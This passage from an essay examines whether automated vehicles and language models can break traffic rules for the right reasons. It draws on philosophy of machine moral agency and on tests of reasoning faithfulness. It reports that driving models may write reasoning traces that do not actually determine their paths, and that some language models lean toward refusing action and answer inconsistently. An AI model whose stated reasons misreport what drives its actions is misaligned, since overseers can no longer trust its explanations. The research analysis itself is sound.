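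A vehicle with an unfaithful trace could still meet the condition on the middle reading, reason-tracking. Its path might respond correctly to the cyclist, the oncoming lorry and the solid line even if the trace has no influence. An assessor testing for reason-tracking would measure only the path, but could still use the trace to choose what to alter in the scene. For example, if the trace mentions traffic behind the vehicle, the assessor could remove that traffic.

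The assessor also needs a standard for judging whether the car responded correctly. Manalu and colleagues measured how far a path moved, and state that a larger movement is not necessarily better or safer. A car that crosses the line sooner because an oncoming lorry has appeared is responding to a relevant consideration, but in the wrong way.

The results of such tests apply only to the version tested. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share the same architecture but were trained differently, and they responded quite differently to the same changes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that long traces are too slow for real-time driving, and that a faster model may keep the better driving that came from training on reasons but lose the link between reasons and actions.

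Engineers can also try to make the stated reason binding. In Cai and colleagues' design, the system cannot choose an action that receives the verdict "not compliant", although its explanation of the verdict may still be a rationalisation. Foutter and colleagues describe a stricter ideal, in which the description depends only on the scene, the justification only on the description, the manoeuvre only on the justification and the path only on the manoeuvre. Changing the manoeuvre from "stay in lane" to "turn right" would then always make the car turn right. The drawback is that the words would have to include every detail the path needs, such as how many centimetres to leave beside a bicycle.

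Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to spot inconsistencies between these steps, and rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. The driving model's traces became 4% more faithful by their measure than under the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare altered scenes. The researchers also prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model could write a perfectly consistent trace and still compute its path some other way.

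After a crash, a court could ask for evidence beyond the model's stated reason for crossing the line. If the manufacturer had kept the camera images and the exact software version, an expert could erase the fallen tree from the images, run the model again and see whether the car would still cross.

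## Can a machine weigh a rule against a value?

A court could find out whether the fallen tree affected the car's path by having the model run again without the tree. Some philosophers would not be persuaded by any result, because they doubt that a machine can weigh the ban on crossing a solid line against a person's safety. They think a vehicle that crosses the line at the right moment has only carried out a calculation.

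How much such doubts matter depends on how one reads Santoni de Sio's same-reasoning condition. If the condition requires moral understanding, a machine that cannot grasp why a cyclist's safety matters would fail it. That inability may be irrelevant if the condition requires only reason-tracking or behavioural match, which concern how the vehicle behaves.

### Can anyone write good judgement down?

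The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments of this kind in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They were writing about weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and they wanted objections that would hold however good the technology became. John Danaher, a philosopher who later sat on the European expert group, set out one of the arguments step by step on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015). Applied to a vehicle instead of a weapon, it goes as follows:

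1. A vehicle can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot do that.
3. A vehicle therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell for the second premise. McDowell argued in 1979 that no moral code, however carefully written, fits every case, and that sooner or later "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that general principles play no part in moral judgement, which always responds to the details of the situation.

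Driving offers some support for McDowell. The Stanford controller would overtake a queue at a red light unless an engineer added a way to recognise such queues, and a ranking of rules can make a vehicle pass dangerously close rather than move slightly into the other lane. The European experts took a similar view of their own ethical principles. According to Santoni de Sio, no "mechanical top-down procedure" can put those principles into practice, so people have to discuss and specify them in context. All this is what one would expect if McDowell were right, but it doesn't prove that a complete list is impossible, since engineers can correct each fault they find.

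The first premise is weaker. Danaher objected that a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 has since learned from labelled recordings when to leave its lane, without being given a formula for how much room to give each hazard. McDowell was writing about codes that a person could state and apply. Even if a trained network counts as a list of billions of numbers, it is far from obvious that no such list could produce a good driver's judgements.

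However, when a vehicle learns from examples, people may be unable to state the principles behind its decisions, and an assessor then has to infer them from experiments. So although learning makes it more plausible that a vehicle could judge well, it also makes it harder to meet Santoni de Sio's demand that the vehicle do so "demonstrably".

A vehicle also needs much less than full moral judgement. A developer could list conditions under which crossing a solid line is clearly right, such as a slow cyclist, a long clear view and no junction nearby. In every other case the vehicle would stay in its lane or ask a human. It would sometimes stay in its lane when a responsible driver would cross, but this wouldn't violate the same-reasoning condition, which applies only to decisions to break a rule.

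McDowell's difficulty would remain in a milder form, because a situation could meet every condition on the list and still be a bad time to cross. The cyclist might, for example, have just looked over her shoulder and be about to swing out. The developer would then need to know how often this happens and how dangerous it is. Staying in the lane can also be the more dangerous choice, as obeying the rule was for Anna Tedla, so the developer cannot make the vehicle safe just by keeping the list very short.

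The argument is therefore a weak objection to behavioural match or reason-tracking in a limited set of situations. It is a stronger objection to a vehicle that depends on written principles and is supposed to handle whatever it meets. It is also less conclusive about moral understanding than it seems, because Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement requires instead of rules. They mention consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust principles and particular judgements until they fit together, and think a computer can have none of these. Danaher is wary of claims about what AI can never do, since they "have a tendency to be disproven".

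### Doing the right thing without a reason

Purves and colleagues' other argument would apply even to a machine whose decisions were as good as a person's:

1. Whoever decides a matter of life and death should act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all.
3. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide such matters.

They do not claim the objection is always decisive. A machine that made far fewer mistakes than people might still be the better choice. Simpson (2024) rejects the argument as unsound, even for weapons, in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*.

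The main example Purves and colleagues give is a sociopathic soldier, and Dombrovszki (2021) quotes it at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier does not enjoy hurting people, but the fact that an act would hurt someone gives him no reason to avoid it. He joins the army of a country that is defending itself, spares civilians and uses no more force than the laws of war allow, all because he likes following orders. Purves and colleagues think it would be wrong to send such a man to fight, and that a machine resembles him in the way that matters.

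A sociopathic driver might give every cyclist two metres because he enjoys keeping to a figure. He could probably get a driving licence, since examiners test how candidates drive and not whether they care about other people. He is still a worry because he lacks the dread of hurting someone that keeps most drivers careful in situations no driving test covers. A driverless vehicle lacks it too, so an assessor needs to test the vehicle in many more situations than an examiner would test a person. But this worry is about how the vehicle will behave, so enough testing could in principle remove it.

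Danaher also asks whether good reasons are worth more than good results. He imagines a human soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine that cannot act for moral reasons but errs 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues can explain the difference, because they separate mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision and moral mistakes. They accept that machines may make fewer of the first two kinds, but hold that a machine still goes wrong morally if it lacks the right reasons.

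They defend this position mainly by appealing to just war theory, in which a right intention is one of the conditions for fighting justly. Traffic law has no such general requirement, and the majority in *Tedla* did not ask about motives. The English defence of necessity does depend on why the driver acted, so a vehicle that had no reasons could not plead it. But the defence exists to protect people from punishment they do not deserve, and a vehicle does not need that protection.

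*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons, so it may be better to use a machine that cannot act for the wrong ones. The comparison suits driving well, because people often break traffic rules out of impatience or irritation, and a vehicle feels neither. But its makers can still give it the habits of an impatient driver. Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because people at Tesla had decided that a full stop was unnecessary.

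That example suggests looking for the reasons in the people responsible for the vehicle. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* suggests that a weapon's behaviour may directly express its commanders' reasons. Dombrovszki likewise thinks it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects both of Purves and colleagues' arguments and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. On the road, the commander's equivalent would be the developer or official who approved the conditions for crossing a line, and one could ask whether that person did so for the cyclist's sake or to shorten journeys.

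Santoni de Sio's condition fits this approach, because in his theory of meaningful human control the relevant reasons belong to people. If Purves and colleagues are right that machines cannot act for reasons, then machines cannot have moral understanding. They could still track reasons, since the sociopathic soldier in Purves and colleagues' own example responds correctly to the difference between a civilian and a combatant.

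### Are cars different from weapons?

Purves and colleagues noticed that their argument might also rule out driverless cars, which they, like most people, thought could do great good. According to Dombrovszki, they gave two reasons for treating cars differently from autonomous weapons. People build cars for the peaceful purpose of making travel safer, and cars rarely have to make lethal decisions, whereas autonomous weapons make them in normal use.

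Dombrovszki finds neither ground convincing. Combatants are legitimate targets in a just war, so he would compare cars and weapons only by how many innocent people they kill, and that difference may be small. A just war also has the good purpose of protecting people and restoring peace. He adds that city traffic, with its unwritten rules, police hand signals and drivers who break the law, may require as much judgement as a battlefield. He asks whether a car could decide when exceeding the speed limit by 10% is appropriate.

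Purves and colleagues accepted that the distinction might fail. If it did, they wrote, any machine that makes morally serious decisions should have to meet a "high bar", and possibly none could.

Most decisions to break a traffic rule are not life-and-death decisions in their sense. A car that crosses a solid line to pass a cyclist is exchanging one small risk for another, as drivers do all day. The argument applies more directly when a vehicle has to choose between collisions, as with the car that stays in its lane and hits a pedestrian to avoid an oncoming car.

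The boundary is not sharp, however. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* points out that even a car's position within its lane can involve the same kind of trade-off as a crash. A car that keeps further from lorries moves closer to whoever is on its other side, which shifts some risk to people who have not agreed to it. If every such choice required a decision-maker with the right reasons, even a vehicle driving lawfully down the middle of its lane would be open to the objection. An objection that applies to all automated driving gives no particular reason to forbid a vehicle to cross a solid line.

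### Does weighing require feeling?

A related doubt is that machines lack the feelings on which human judgement depends. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, which people seem to need for moral decisions. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, develops the fullest version of this argument. It can be set out in four steps:

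1. To act for a moral reason, one must value something, which means that it matters to one.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Algorithms therefore cannot act for moral reasons, and are not moral agents.

Her example is a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The robot does what a kind person would do, but it has no wish to relieve the person's aching arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. She argues that the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. This describes a rulebook or a cost function quite accurately.

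Véliz also argues that an algorithm cannot assess the goal its makers gave it, and that people can only program it, not persuade it with good reasons. Language models complicate the last point. GPT-4.1 never overtook the cyclist until researchers gave it a list of considerations to weigh, and then it usually did. That looks a little like persuasion, but the model also changed its decision when asked for a short explanation, which a persuaded person would not do.

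Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the link between moral agency and feeling. Semler imagines a future robot with every sophisticated capacity except consciousness, and argues that it could still act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. In one of Semler's examples, drivers often brake or steer without being aware of each movement, yet these are still actions. Someone can also believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of that belief, without the belief feeling like anything.

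According to Semler, having a concept is harder than using a word correctly. It may require being able to recombine ideas freely, so that anyone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "cats are cute". An assessor could adapt this into a test for vehicles. A vehicle that treats danger from behind as a reason to drive around a fallen tree should also treat it as a reason to drive around a broken-down van, even if its training never paired that danger with a van. The test could provide evidence that a vehicle lacks the concept, but could not prove that it has it.

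Semler does not claim that existing systems have these capacities. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) conclude that current AI lacks genuine agency because it works within objectives set in advance and cannot reflect critically on them. Their conclusion does not rest on AI's lack of feeling, and they do not rule out that future systems could reflect in this way. They therefore agree with Véliz about today's vehicles, but differ on the reasons and on the prospects for future ones.

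The dispute about consciousness may make no practical difference to a decision to cross a solid line. In Véliz's thought experiment, a moral zombie behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences. A zombie and a conscious driver who came up behind the cyclist would wait, check and cross in the same way, and no experiment could tell them apart. Véliz's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a machine can have moral understanding, but not to doubt that it can match a human driver's behaviour or track reasons.

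She does make one claim that could affect reason-tracking. She says that no system will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately unless it is sentient. This could turn out to be true as a prediction about how machines will perform in unfamiliar situations. But the zombie example cannot support it, because the zombie responds as well as anyone despite not being sentient.

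### Sound decisions without a moral agent

Véliz's conclusion is that algorithms are not moral agents, and it does not follow that their decisions are unprincipled. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. The definitions below follow Véliz's summary, and the examples from the road are new:

| Kind of agent | What it can do | Example on the road |
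|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Affect people for better or worse | Any car that could hit someone |
| Implicit ethical agent | Behave well because its designers had ethics in mind | A car that may straddle a solid line only to pass a cyclist, with a set gap |
| Explicit ethical agent | Identify an ethical problem and work out a solution | A car that notices that obeying a rule has become dangerous, in a situation nobody prepared it for |
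| Full ethical agent | Do the same, with consciousness, intentionality and free will | A human driver |

A cash machine is a standard example of an implicit ethical agent. It pays out the right amount and charges the right account, although it has no concept of theft. Its designers' honesty governs what it does. In the same way, concern for cyclists can govern a car's decision to cross a line if the people who set the conditions for crossing had that concern and tested whether the car's behaviour reflected it.

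Implicit agency is enough for a vehicle to match a responsible driver's behaviour, and to track reasons wherever its designers foresaw the relevant considerations. Beyond those situations, the vehicle would need something like explicit agency, and it is hard to say whether any existing system has that. A rulebook can resolve combinations of rules that no engineer has thought about, but it cannot detect that a rule is missing. A language model's output may include a consideration nobody listed, but the reasons it gives may not be what determines the vehicle's path.

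Véliz rejects the distinction between explicit and full agents because she thinks a system without feelings could never identify and solve ethical problems for itself. If she is right, a vehicle can be trusted to break a rule only in the kinds of situation its designers prepared it for. Developers could accept that limit for a bus route with three known places where lorries unload, but it would be a serious handicap for a taxi that goes anywhere in a city.

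She also argues that if the vehicle is not a moral agent, somebody else has to answer for what it does. The European experts likewise wanted people to remain ultimately responsible for how vehicles behave. A company could not defend an unjustified crossing by saying that the car had made its own decision.

### Should anyone build machines that reason about ethics?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins approached the matter differently in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They asked whether there is any good reason to give machines moral reasoning, and put the burden of proof on those who want to build them:

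1. Companies should not sell machines with moral reasoning unless there is a good reason to build them.
2. The usual reasons, such as preventing harm, earning public trust and reasoning better than people do, are not good enough.
3. Until someone finds a better reason, commercial development should stop.

On preventing harm, they answer that a machine can be safe without being moral. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone's arm prevents an injury, but nobody would call it a moral reasoner. Similarly, a driverless shuttle stuck behind a broken-down lorry can stop and ask a supervisor, or lawmakers can write an exception into the traffic code. Both options, the first two in Recommendation 4, let the shuttle pass the lorry without deciding for itself whether to set a rule aside.

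Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had given the main answer ten years earlier in *Moral Machines* (2009). They wrote that driverless systems "put machines in the position of making split-second decisions" on which lives may depend. Designers cannot foresee all of those decisions, so Wallach and Allen wanted machines to have "functional morality", an ability, well short of full moral agency, to detect and respond to ethically relevant features of a situation. Véliz thinks that talk of machines making decisions is often only a figure of speech. But whatever the vehicle's response is called, a supervisor has no time to intervene when a mattress is 25 metres ahead.

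Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Making moral machines* (2020), arguing that there are strong reasons to continue developing moral machines responsibly. Formosa later doubted whether current AI has genuine agency, but this does not contradict the earlier argument, because a system could have useful moral skills without being an agent in the full sense. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* goes further and argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements. A driving system is not meant to be generally intelligent, so that argument gives little support to building moral reasoning into cars.

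Part of the disagreement may be about words. A car that leaves its lane to avoid a mattress, but only if the other lane is empty, is a "safe" machine to van Wynsberghe and Robbins and could be a simple case of functional morality to Wallach and Allen. Safety and functional morality are hard to separate when a car chooses its lane position, because a program that divides space between a lorry and a cyclist has to give each of them some weight, and those weights need to be justified even if the result is called a safety feature.

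Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' argument is about whether anyone should try to build a vehicle that could meet the same-reasoning condition. On that question, Santoni de Sio partly agrees with them, as he would let the vehicle decide only where a suitable human cannot. The argument does not show that a vehicle would fail the condition on any reading.

### Right answers and right reasons in language models

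Much of this debate took place before machines could discuss ethics fluently. Researchers can now test how language models handle moral problems, and the better tests do more than count correct answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish giving an appropriate answer from giving it because of the morally relevant considerations. This is close to the distinction between behavioural match and reason-tracking.

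A model that weighs a rule against a value should give the same answer however the question is worded. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with representative samples of Americans. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall result, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no" regardless of wording, so the same model could recommend opposite actions in the same dilemma. The researchers found similar biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and traced them to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

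An assessor could test a driving model for the same fault by asking both "Should the car cross the line?" and "Should the car stay behind the line?" about each scene. If the model answers "no" to the first question in 70 of 100 scenes and "no" to the second in 60, it must have rejected both options in at least 70 + 60 − 100 = 30 scenes. The cyclist and the oncoming traffic were the same for both questions, so something else must have caused the contradiction.

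A preference for doing nothing is harder to detect because it can look like respect for the law. Either could explain why GPT-4.1 refused to overtake when it had no list of reasons. Stop signs offer a way to distinguish the two, because a car breaks the solid-line rule by doing something but breaks the stop-sign rule by failing to brake. If a model refuses to cross a solid line into an empty lane but rolls past a stop sign at similar risk, respect for the law probably doesn't explain the refusal.

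Other researchers grade the reasoning itself. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts thought good reasoning should meet, such as identifying the relevant considerations and weighing the trade-offs between them. A model's size and scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it met these criteria. Developers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be better at judging when to break a rule.

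Some models in *MoReBench* also leaned towards particular moral theories, especially a utilitarianism that judges each act by its results, and Kant's ethics of duty. Either theory could be a poor guide to whether a vehicle should cross the solid line. The first might favour crossing for a tiny gain in safety, and the second might forbid crossing if the traffic code counted as an absolute duty.

A vehicle could score well on reasoning without acting on that reasoning, since the reasons a driving model writes can have little effect on its path. A high score would not establish moral understanding either, because a well-educated sociopath or Véliz's zombie could meet all the experts' criteria.
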